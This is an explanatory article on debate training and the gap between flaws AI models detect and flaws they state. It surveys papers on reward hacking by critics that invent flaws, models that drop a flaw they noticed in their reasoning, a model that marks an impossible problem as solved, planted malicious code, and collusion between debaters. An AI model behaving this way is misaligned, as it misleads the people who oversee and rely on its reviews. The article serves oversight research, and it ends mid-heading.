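# Adversarial and debate training as an incentive for AI models to state the flaws they detect

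## Flaws a model detects but does not state

In debate training, one language model answers a question, another earns reward by exposing errors in the answer, and a judge decides whether the answer stands. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method so that people could supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Part of its appeal is that when a model can already tell that something is wrong with an answer, debate training might get it to state the flaw.

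Suppose a function should return the last ten entries of a log but returns only nine. A programmer asks a model whether the function contains a bug, yes or no, and the model puts 90% of its probability on yes. When she asks the same model for review comments, it suggests a clearer variable name and a longer docstring but doesn't mention the missing entry. A colleague who sees only the comments will merge the code. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) interviewed the then co-lead of OpenAI's superalignment team about this kind of situation, in which the model "can smell" a problem but leaves it out of its written review.

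### Discrimination and critique

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question and an answer, and tested two abilities separately. A yes-or-no question tested discrimination, the ability to tell whether the answer is flawed without having to say how. A request for a written criticism tested critique, the ability to put a specific flaw into words. The model did not need to write anything for the yes-or-no task. They divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" to get a score between 0 and 1.

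In one of their examples, a model summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, but the story took place inside the video game Minecraft. A judgement that the summary is flawed could rest on a vague mismatch between summary and story. A written critique demands more, because it has to identify the omission of the video game setting in a form that a reader can check against the text. The discrimination-critique gap is the amount by which a model's discrimination exceeds its critique, and Saunders and colleagues were also the first to measure it. *Critique-RL* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using "discriminability" for assessing an answer and "helpfulness" for the written feedback that another model uses to revise it.

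The gap matters even when the yes-or-no score is available, because a bare score gives a person nothing to verify or repair. Leike also made a safety argument to Filan. If a model plants a hidden malicious routine in some code, it presumably has the information that the routine is there, and so does a second copy of the model with the same weights. If copies reliably state what they detect, the second copy will report the routine. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives much the same motive, which is to supervise models that might mislead people or hide information from them.

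The argument depends on Leike's sense of "detect", which is that the information is somewhere in the model's internal activations and further training on labelled examples can bring it out as a yes or a no. Filan objected that such training may only teach the model to recognise what looks like a problem to the people who supply the labels. Leike replied that AI systems could introduce the flaws on purpose and people could verify the reason the altered version is worse. He conceded that even this is not truly ground truth, meaning a known correct answer to check against.

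### How a verdict becomes a reward

Three roles recur in this literature. The generator, which some papers call the proposer, the prover or Alice, produces the answer. The critic, sometimes called Bob, argues against the answer or points out its flaws. The judge, a person or a model, reads the exchange and accepts or rejects the answer. One model can play both generator and critic with different prompts.

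Reinforcement learning uses the judge's verdicts to train the generator and the critic. The model being trained produces several outputs for the same prompt, each output is scored, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from a program when a program can check the answer, as with a sum. Otherwise it has to come from a judge's verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled a model judge eight times on each exchange and rewarded the generator with the fraction of votes in its favour. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The reward doesn't depend on the judge's reasons, so a vote won by bluster counts as much as one won by a sound argument.

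When the judge is a model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model judge can score a long summary or an open-ended piece of research, where no answer key exists and human judgement is slow and expensive. But any fixed judge makes systematic errors, and models learn to exploit them during training. Gaining reward this way instead of doing the task well is called reward hacking. A generator might do it by writing wrong solutions that look finished and confident, and a critic by inventing errors or describing trivial ones as catastrophic.

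### Three reasons for silence

The OpenAI post refers to problems that models "can't or don't articulate". These are two different situations, and a third belongs with them. In all three, the reader sees a review that reports no bug.

*The model cannot put the flaw into words.* Saunders and colleagues point out that anyone can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, but that it is much harder to explain why a certain photograph of a cat does not show a dog. A model may also detect flaws from something that is not itself a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that, in their summarisation data, a model could recognise from the writing style which worker had written an answer, and guess that the answer is flawed because this worker makes more mistakes than others. The guess would often be right, although it was not based on any particular mistake. Other flaws are real but hard to point to. OpenAI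 notes in its account of CriticGPT, a code-reviewing model, that mistakes in practice can be spread across many parts of an answer.

A model may be able to state a flaw it has detected but leave it out because its training gave it no reason to mention it. This can be seen in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of recommendation requests that contain faulty premises, measures such omissions with a critique suppression rate. Among responses whose reasoning identifies the faulty premise, this is the share whose final answer does not mention it. Inability is a poor explanation for these omissions, since the reasoning already contains the criticism. The cause is harder to tell when the reasoning does not mention the flaw either. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recover from a mistake planted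 in their own reasoning and reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake, which could be due to a missing ability or a missing incentive.

Training gives a model no incentive to state a real flaw if the judge would not believe it, because the statement then earns the same reward as silence. Irving and colleagues noted at the outset that a flaw can be too subtle for a person to detect, and too hard to judge even after someone points it out. A critic's earlier mistakes may also count against it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, ran critics without private reasoning space. These critics would often announce several "flaws", realise one after another that they were not flaws, and then settle on a real one, by which point the judge had good reason to be suspicious. Some judges hardly examine the content. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026)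 calls a verdict a "shortcut" if the judge repeats a debater's claim as though that verified it, or defers because the generator and critic agree.

### What an opponent's incentive can reach

Irving and colleagues described a game in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent gains exactly what the other loses. Many later experiments use an asymmetric version in which a generator answers, a critic attacks the answer, and the generator may get a rebuttal.

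Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits the idea to Michael and colleagues and treats it as a worst case of learning from human feedback, since the model's whole task is to convince the judge. Designs vary, and in *When does debate help a weak judge?* the consultant wrote and defended its own answer, while the debate condition added a critic that could either attack the answer or agree with it. Such a critic has less incentive to find flaws than one whose reward falls with every vote for the generator.

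Self-play is training in which copies of one model take both sides. Each side's improvement makes the other's task harder, and neither starts with greater basic ability because they have the same weights. Self-play with large models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers use best-of-N as a substitute, sampling N outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. Arcadia Alignment calculates the exact effect for a finite pool of K answers, ranked by the judge's score so that rank K is the best. If n answers are drawn with replacement and the top one is kept, the answer of rank k is selected with probability (k/K)ⁿ − ((k−1)/K)ⁿ. The first term is the chance that no draw beats it, and the second removes the cases in which every draw falls below it. With 50 answers, ten draws raise the top answer's chance of selection from 2% to about 18%. For a critic, the ranking is reversed, so the selected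 critique is the one that most lowers the generator's score. Best-of-N does not change the weights, so it cannot show what a model would learn on one question and carry over to the next.

A zero-sum reward directly addresses only one of the reasons for silence, the lack of any reward for speaking. In the log function example, suppose a judge would accept the function by six votes to two (the numbers are invented). A critic that comments on variable names earns 0.25, the share of votes against the function. If it instead points out the missing entry and four votes switch to rejection, it earns 0.75, and training makes that kind of comment more common.

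If the judge cannot follow the explanation, the vote stays at six and the true statement gets a reward of 0.25, the same as the empty one. If an angry paragraph about a nonexistent memory leak would turn three votes, it gets 0.625, and the same incentive now favours the invented flaw. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the angry paragraph would be a losing strategy against an opponent able to answer it. The incentive can still help indirectly with a sceptical judge, because it rewards the critic for finding a form of the objection that the judge can confirm. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) includes this in its definition of a critique, which requires a claim and a "witness" sufficient for a verifier to evaluate the claim. For the log function, a test that prints nine lines would be a sufficient witness.

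Reward helps least when a critic suspects a flaw but cannot put it into words. It can make the model search longer for something it can state, perhaps another flaw in the same answer, but it cannot turn a hunch based on writing style into an actual defect. Saunders and colleagues list flaws that a model cannot articulate among the limits of their whole approach, and suggest that they may be a core difficulty of alignment.

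### The verdict, the answer and the named flaw

Debate can improve three things in an experiment. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict agrees with ground truth. Generator accuracy is how often the generator's own answer is correct. Critique validity is whether the flaw a critique names is in the answer.

Suppose a generator calculates 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, and gets 398. The second product should be 68, which makes the correct answer 408. A critic claims instead that 17 × 20 is 360, and this persuades the judge to reject the answer. The judge is right to reject it, but the flaw the critic stated does not exist. The table lists this case alongside others from the same calculation.

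| Generator's answer | Critic's claim | Judge | Verdict right? | Answer right? | Flaw real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 17 × 4 is 68 | rejects | yes | no | yes |
| 398 | 17 × 20 is 360 | rejects | yes | no | no |
| 398 | 17 × 4 is 68 | accepts | no | no | yes |
| 408 | 17 × 20 is 360 | rejects | no | yes | no |

Cases like the second row occur in practice. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark of models that review hardware designs, includes a circuit module with a faulty reset. Two models flagged the module as buggy, but they blamed a legal language construct and never mentioned the reset. A score based only on verdicts counts both reviews as successes, and a reviewer that rejects nearly everything will get many successes of this kind.

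Judge accuracy and generator accuracy can also diverge during training. If a critic is so aggressive that correct answers win only two of the judge's eight votes and wrong answers win one, the judge's majority vote rejects every answer, including all the correct ones. The generator can still improve, because correct answers score higher than wrong ones and reinforcement learning uses that difference. Conversely, if the generator is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for correct and incorrect acceptances and rejections, and is less distorted by an imbalance between correct and wrong answers.

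Critique validity is the hardest of these to establish. An answer key shows whether 398 is right, but no key lists the valid objections to it. In *RTLReviewBench*, two model judges saw the specification, the buggy and corrected modules, and the failing simulation output, then labelled each explanation as grounded, spurious or vague. A third model resolved disagreements, and a person checked every explanation labelled spurious. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) also used known flaws, to separate reviews that identify the specific flaw from reviews that raise concerns but miss it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* counts a critique as valid when a verifier with a limited budget upholds it, which is workable, but the verifier's mistakes become errors in the result. Human verifiers also make mistakes. OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after CriticGPT described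 bugs that were not there. Filan raised a long-run concern with Leike that a critic trained on human approval might learn "pseudo-critiques" that only sound good, and that people who rely on them would then train the next critic to the same standard.

How much this matters depends on what the training is for. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they discard all of the debate except the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie. In their view, the protocol has still worked if the generator's answers are correct. By contrast, the programmer with the log function already has her answer, and the only part of the exchange she can use is the critic's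 sentence about the missing entry.

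## Measuring the gap between detecting a flaw and stating it

A yes-or-no score and a written critique are different kinds of output, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Saunders and colleagues instead used each to choose among several answers a model had written to the same question. They picked one answer with the help of the score and another with the help of the critiques, then compared the quality of the two.

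The researchers fine-tuned five pretrained language models of different ability on human demonstrations. The main task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Paid labellers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for this task, criticised summaries written by the models, and marked model-written critiques as helpful or not. An answer counted as flawed if a labeller wrote a critique of it, and otherwise as sound. Each model trained to answer, discriminate and critique at the same time, so what it learned from one task should have been available for the others.

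### Choosing between two answers

The measurement uses three quantities, all of which describe the quality of the generator's answers:

- G is the average quality of a single sampled answer.
- D is the quality of the best of N answers according to the discriminator, which keeps the answer with the lowest probability of being flawed.
- C is the quality of the best of N answers according to the model's critiques. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person decides whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the least severe criticism wins.

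The discrimination-critique gap is D minus C. Suppose N = 2, and a model writes two summaries of the Minecraft story's setting (all the numbers here are invented). The first places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the second correctly mentions the video game. The discriminator gives the first a 0.8 probability of being flawed and the second 0.3, so it keeps the second. The model then criticises the first for an overlong sentence, which a person marks as trivial, and the second for leaving out the king's name, which the person marks as moderately serious. Selecting the summary with the less serious critique therefore picks the worse one, even though the model's own score favoured the better one.

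Now suppose this is repeated for 100 questions, and each selected answer is compared with one of the two candidates, chosen at random. Half the time, that candidate is the selected answer itself, which counts as half a win. Otherwise it is the other candidate, and the selected answer wins if it is the better of the two. A selector that keeps the better answer with probability p therefore has an expected win rate of 0.25 + p/2.

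| Selector | Better answer kept | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (G) | 50 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Critiques (C) | 70 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Discriminator (D) | 80 of 100 | 0.65 |
| Perfect choice | 100 of 100 | 0.75 |

The gap in this example is 0.05, a fifth of the 0.25 difference between a perfect choice and a random one. With N candidates, the selected answer is compared with itself with probability 1/N, so the highest possible win rate is 1 − 1/(2N).

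Saunders and colleagues preferred best-of-N to plain accuracy because accuracy depends on how often a model writes flawed answers, which varied between their models. Best-of-N also compares answers to the same question, so a discriminator can't score better by recognising that a question is hard or by calling every answer flawed.

### Where the gap appeared

On summarisation, with human ratings as ground truth, the gap between discrimination and critique was positive and stayed about the same size from the weakest model to the strongest. It did not shrink even though larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, despite those summaries being harder to criticise.

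The other tasks were synthetic, and programs could check both the answers and the critiques. In 3-SAT, a model assigns true or false to variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds, and a valid critique names a clause that fails. The gap was positive for this task too. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers, for RACE (a set of multiple-choice reading questions) and, in an appendix, for alphabetising. The gap may have shrunk with model size on most synthetic tasks, but the trend was the opposite on RACE.

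A negative gap means that the critiques picked better answers than the yes-or-no score did. This can happen even if stating a flaw is harder than detecting one, because a program checks the critiques when C is measured. Suppose a model answers 1,505,629 to 505,579 + 900,050 and is unsure whether the sum is right. Its yes-or-no score will reflect that doubt. If it has to write a critique, it may guess that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The program confirms the guess, and the critique counts toward C even though the model was unsure about the flaw. The discriminator cannot test its guesses against the truth in this way.

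This help is an advantage when a person is involved, since a specific claim is often easy to check. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly but agreed with 95.3% of a much stronger model's verdicts about critiques. However, the help also means that D minus C understates how much the model leaves unsaid. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would turn positive if the model had to score its own critiques instead of having the program check them, but they did not test this.

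They did test whether more attempts would help on summarisation. Showing a person eight critiques of each answer worked better than showing only the one the model scored highest of eight, which worked better than showing a single critique. The model could therefore state some flaws that its first critique missed. Even with eight critiques, selection still seemed to do worse than the discriminator.

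Another of their tests approximated a simple two-step debate, in which a generator answers, a critic criticises, and the judge accepts the answer only if the criticism is not helpful. They used pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries, and picked the honest one using the model's helpfulness score for its best critique. Sampling more critiques made the choice more accurate, but accuracy levelled off below that of the yes-or-no score. They called this a negative result, though not a decisive one. The helpfulness scores may have been higher for nitpicks than for severe flaws. The labellers' mistakes may also have been due to carelessness, which averages out over a large training set, whereas debate has more to offer when people are wrong in a consistent direction.

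### Critiques as help for people

The same models wrote critiques that people found useful. In a separate experiment, labellers looked for flaws in summaries, and some labellers were given up to eight model-written critiques to help them. Those with critiques found something to criticise in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for those without. They also gave the summaries a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6.

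By itself, this might only show that people accept criticism they are shown. Saunders and colleagues therefore also used summaries in which human writers had planted a flaw and recorded what it was. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without, with a standard error of about 5 points on each figure. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones. With assistance, people therefore named more real flaws without a noticeably larger share of false ones.

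This is fairly good evidence about critique validity, because someone knew in advance what was wrong with each summary. It is compatible with a positive gap, since useful critiques can still omit much of what the model detects. Even with help, labellers missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

### What else could produce a gap

A positive gap can come from something other than real flaws that the model detects but does not state. On summarisation, the discriminator could have recognised a careless worker's writing style, which would raise D without giving the model a flaw to state. This cannot explain the gap on 3-SAT, where there is no style to recognise.

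The human ratings are a weaker point. Labellers agreed on only about 75% of comparisons, both between answers and between critiques, and the assistance experiment shows how much they overlooked when working alone. Random disagreement pulls both D and C towards 0.5 and can hide a gap. Flaws that labellers never notice are a worse problem. The discriminator learned to predict when a labeller would write a critique, so these flaws are unlikely to raise its score, and a labeller might well mark a critique that names one as invalid. Filan's objection about training on human labels applies too.

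Some of the gap may be knowledge that no critic could put into words. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, give the example of a debater who has to defend a prediction of the next word in a document. A language model can predict the next word very well by combining many faint statistical patterns that it may be unable to list. If a less likely word is easier to defend, debate training could reward the model for switching to it, in which case the attempt to close the gap would make the answer worse.

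For adversarial training, the most important limitation is that nobody rewarded these models for exposing errors. They learned to imitate critiques that labellers had written, and Saunders and colleagues note that such a model is unlikely to produce a critique that no labeller would have written. The model's critiques would therefore omit flaws that labellers rarely mentioned, even if the model could describe them. This makes the 2022 gap a baseline, measured without an incentive to expose errors. Researchers have since trained code critics with reinforcement learning and, in mathematics, compared a critic trained to classify answers with one trained to convince a judge.

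### Measurements on later models

Few studies of models from 2025 and 2026 compare detection with stated critiques in the same model, and the closest ones do not use best-of-N. They usually have the model give a verdict and an explanation in a single reply, then compare the explanation with a known flaw. This method is simpler to run, but the verdict and the explanation can influence each other, and a lucky guess counts as detection.

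Recchia and colleagues tested five models on solutions whose errors experts had annotated. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the first error. Expert programmers showed a similar gap when they assessed arguments about whether a piece of code was correct. Their verdicts were right 92.2% of the time, but their explanations of faulty arguments matched the reference explanation only 59.6% of the time. For both programmers and models, some of the gap may come from describing the same error differently or finding another real one.

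In the same work, annotators found problems in 323 of 648 GPT-4 arguments for the correct verdict on a program. This is evidence that GPT-4 often explained code badly, but not that it detected bugs and failed to state them. GPT-4 had failed to detect the bugs in the flawed programs in this set, and it wrote the arguments against those programs after a prompt had told it that there was a bug.

The same caution applies to a larger study of security flaws. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 114 vulnerable pieces of code and the repaired version of each, and asked for a verdict and a root cause. GPT-5 compared each stated cause with a diagnosis verified by human experts. Across two prompts, 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) came with the wrong reasoning. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless line,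 and praised the line with the real bug as good practice.

These results may overstate the gap between detecting a flaw and stating it, because many of the correct verdicts were probably guesses, with no detected flaw to state. With the basic prompt, only 1,172 of 2,280 verdicts (about 51%) were correct, and a model that called every sample vulnerable would have scored 50%. Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, as one would expect from a model that labels nearly every sample vulnerable. A best-of-N test would have given it no credit for those flags.

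Other results suggest a smaller gap, at least for some models. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), human raters gave Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations an average of 1.942 out of 2, and models that were worse at detection also made more mistakes in their explanations. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues had seven models choose between a sound answer and one with a planted error. Among correct choices on the hardest items, the share with a supporting reason ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 95% interval for the Gemini figure runs from 11% to 78%, and they treat the measure as exploratory. These numbers don't give a reliable ranking of models, and they show no trend over time.

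A model can also identify a flaw while reasoning but leave it out of its final answer. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* is a 2025 study of questions with contradictory premises.

In one problem from that study, a knitter uses both "1/4 of a skein" and "182 yards" of yarn, which cannot both be true. DeepSeek-R1 detected and resolved the conflict in its reasoning, but its answer did not mention it. The critique suppression rate in *RPCBench*, which measures such omissions, was 26.9% across seven models. It varied from 12.5% to 73.2% between groups of errors, so the average is a poor guide to the rate for any particular kind of flaw.

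A model can also state the flaw and then ignore it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes a beam problem with a gauge reading that contradicts the physics. GPT-6 Astra reported that it could not solve the problem and explained why. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the model of the beam, but still returned a solution and marked the problem as solved. A program that read only the status would miss the flaw, even though the full reply states it.

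In other cases, the model may not regard the omission as a flaw. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of replies to people in crisis, gave models a criterion and asked them to compare finished replies. They failed to tell compliant replies from non-compliant ones in only 4.1% of cases. Yet when a model received its own account of what its reply lacked, the resulting reply met the criterion just 53.2% of the time. Models often defended their omissions, including in 39.4% of their justifications about actionable resources. An incentive to state flaws would have to overcome this disagreement about what counts as a flaw, as well as any reluctance to state one.

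The reverse pattern appears in medicine. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. The models' most common failure was to report an error in both notes. On one dataset, they still identified the erroneous sentence in an average of 70% of these failed pairs. A person checking the stated errors could recover information missing from the verdicts, much as the checking program did for addition.

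Measurements inside the model come closest to Leike's broad sense of "detect", but they are the hardest to connect to a critique. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, recognised corrupted context almost perfectly but did not predict whether the model's final answer would be wrong. So a model may represent that something is wrong with its input without having detected a flaw in its answer.

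Planted errors may also make silent detection look more common than it is. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, the models that recovered from planted mistakes almost never recovered from their own. The recovery rate for their own mistakes was 1.9% for one small model on school mathematics and below 1% in every other case. A critic in debate training mostly faces unplanted errors, made by a generator that may share its weights.

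## When theory says an opponent gains by naming a flaw

Unlike the models in the 2022 measurements, a critic in debate earns reward by exposing errors, so we can work out when it should state a flaw it has detected. This depends mainly on how the judge reacts to true and false objections. It also depends on whether the critic can locate the error, since a critic may know that an argument fails without knowing where.

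### One path through the argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate their game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the debate stopped after two statements, the judge might have forgotten about the passport, and after three, might not know about the expedited service. The debate should therefore end only when the losing player has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

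Neither player lists everything relevant to the choice. If Alice responded to the suggestion of Bali by proposing Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The debate follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments. When both players choose their best moves, the result is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better.

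The theory depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question for each setting. If the claim holds, they expect both players to tell the truth at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses complexity theory to show which problems a weak judge might be able to settle with the players' help. Suppose the judge can only run polynomial-time algorithms, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one player supplies solutions for the judge to check, the judge can settle the problems in the class NP. If two players alternate for a polynomial number of turns and play perfectly, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory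 and unlimited time. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes are below a huge number x, and how many are below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, this takes about 100 splits. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number. Bob has to identify a wrong count at every split, which he can do because the theory assumes both players have unlimited computing power.

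Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment without language. Two players saw an image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but the judge did not. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels. The honest player argued for the true digit and the liar for another. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher.

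| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar commits to a digit | Debate, liar does not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

In the version with commitment, the liar tried each of the nine wrong digits in a separate game, and the honest player got credit for an image only if every lie failed. Commitment still helped the honest player a great deal, because it knew which wrong digit the liar was claiming and could choose pixels that were evidence against that digit.

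These figures measure judge accuracy under strong play. The researchers did not train the players, which chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge. They also decided in advance which player would be honest, and neither player could misreport a pixel. The experiment therefore can't show whether training makes a critic state flaws, or whether a critic would choose real flaws over invented ones. Even true pixels could mislead the judge. The liar succeeded most often when it claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player couldn't point out a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

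### When naming the flaw pays

In the asymmetric version of the game, let r be the probability that the judge accepts the generator's answer after hearing everything, including any rebuttal. The generator earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. If the critic has found a real flaw, it has three options:

- It can concede that the answer looks right, after which the judge accepts with probability a.
- It can name the real flaw, after which the judge accepts with probability b.
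- It can invent a flaw, after which the judge accepts with probability c.

Naming the real flaw is the critic's best choice only if b is smaller than both a and c. If b is smaller than a but larger than c, the critic does better by naming the flaw than by staying silent, but better still by saying something false.

The table gives the critic's payoff, 1 − r, for two judges. All the figures are invented for illustration.

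| Answer | Judge | Concede | Name the real flaw | Invent a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | careful | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Flawed | swayed by loud claims | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sound | careful | 0.05 | none to name | 0.10 |
| Sound | swayed by loud claims | 0.05 | none to name | 0.45 |

Suppose the answer is the log function with the missing entry. The careful judge accepts it 70% of the time if the critic concedes, but only 15% of the time after seeing a test that exposes the bug. Inventing a memory leak would do little to lower the acceptance rate, because the generator can usually show that there is no leak.

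The other judge barely understands the test but finds the memory leak alarming. Naming the missing entry still earns the opponent more reward than conceding, but less than writing about the leak. Irving and colleagues' central claim is, in effect, that good judges are like the careful one.

If the function is correct, the careful judge accepts it 95% of the time when the critic concedes and 90% of the time when the critic invents a flaw. The false alarm rarely works, but it doubles the critic's expected payoff by raising the chance of rejection from 5% to 10%. The zero-sum reward favours false alarms about sound answers whenever they lower the chance of acceptance. To remove the incentive, the judge would have to accept a sound answer at least as often after a false objection as after a concession.

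In the original, symmetric game, Irving and colleagues let both players give the same answer. The judge rewards whoever said the most useful true thing, so an honest player can agree with its opponent and still win by explaining the answer better. A critic whose reward depends on the answer being rejected cannot win by agreeing. Irving and colleagues rejected the idea of rewarding both players when both are honest, because nobody has an independent test of honesty and two players with a shared reward could collude on lies that sound consistent. Trained critics do invent flaws in practice, and some researchers have responded by making the reward depend on whether the named flaw is real.

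The generator's training signal is the difference in r between sound and flawed answers, which can be calculated from the same figures. If the critic always concedes, the difference is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 with either judge. If the critic instead makes the move that earns it the most reward each time, the signal triples to 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 with the careful judge but weakens slightly to 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 with the other.

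The way the judge's votes become a reward also affects the critic's honesty. Suppose a modest true objection reliably wins 40% of the votes, while a wild accusation wins all of them one time in four and none otherwise. If only a majority earns a reward, the modest objection always loses, so the critic does better with the accusation. If the critic earns its share of the votes, the modest objection earns 0.40 on average and the accusation 0.25. Irving and colleagues suggested graded scores because a player who is behind in a win-or-lose game benefits from taking more risk.

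### Knowing that an argument fails but not where

Suppose the critic knows that the generator's answer is wrong but no longer knows what the flaw is. The generator defends the answer with an argument of n steps, exactly one of which is false, and the critic has to guess which. With the careful judge from the table, a critic that attacks a random step can expect 0.85/n + 0.40(1 − 1/n). This is 0.445 for ten steps and about 0.405 for a hundred, compared with 0.40 for an invented flaw. In a long argument, the critic gains almost nothing from knowing that the answer is wrong.

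In an obfuscated argument, a few steps are flawed, but the argument is too large to search for them. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps to attack. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after dishonest debaters in their experiments with people repeatedly built such arguments about physics.

One simple example involves RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody is known to have factored. The honest debater claims that it has prime factors smaller than itself and supports this with a primality test, a fast procedure that can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to reliably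 say which. The test shows that the dishonest argument contains an error but doesn't identify which step is wrong.

The dishonest debater can turn the same complaint against the honest argument, claiming that the proof behind the primality test must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two complicated arguments, each with an opponent who says it is wrong but can't say where. When the judge checks a single step, it is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They were more worried about their physics questions, where they found no feature that a judge could use to tell the two arguments apart.

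They give a general recipe for building these arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. An opponent who knows the answer is wrong can't tell whether to attack the subclaim or the inference, and the debater defends whichever part the opponent attacks with another argument of the same kind.

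An honest debater often has to give a long argument too. Experts may know something through concepts and intuitions built up over many cases, which they have to replace with dozens of small steps that a layperson can check. One honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped out had about 30 parts with less than half of it expanded. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that somebody could verify with that amount of computation, a far smaller set than PSPACE.

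### Writing out every step

One reply is to make the generator write down its entire argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest player needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs much less time than the players and consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the argument is.

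The generator produces a transcript that contains every step of its reasoning. Each step depends on only a few earlier entries, so the critic can check the steps one by one and point to one that is wrong. In a 10,000-step transcript, the critic may have to check every step, but the judge checks only the one the critic points to. A critic that can check the steps can also name the flaw, because its search ends at a specific step.

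Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every draft in full during training. A human rater would see only a small, fixed number of sentences. They also allow for raters who answer inconsistently, in which case the honest player wins with a probability above one half instead of always winning, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

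The protocols need an argument short enough to write out, with steps that people could judge correctly if they took enough care. A model that knows something only through patterns absorbed from many examples may have no such argument. Barnes and Christiano had already noted that with enough computation to check every step, the debaters could simply write out complete proofs and have a model look for flaws. The 2023 protocols save a great deal of human effort, but they do not fulfil the original hope of settling a huge argument by exploring one small part of it.

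### Rewarding calibrated doubt

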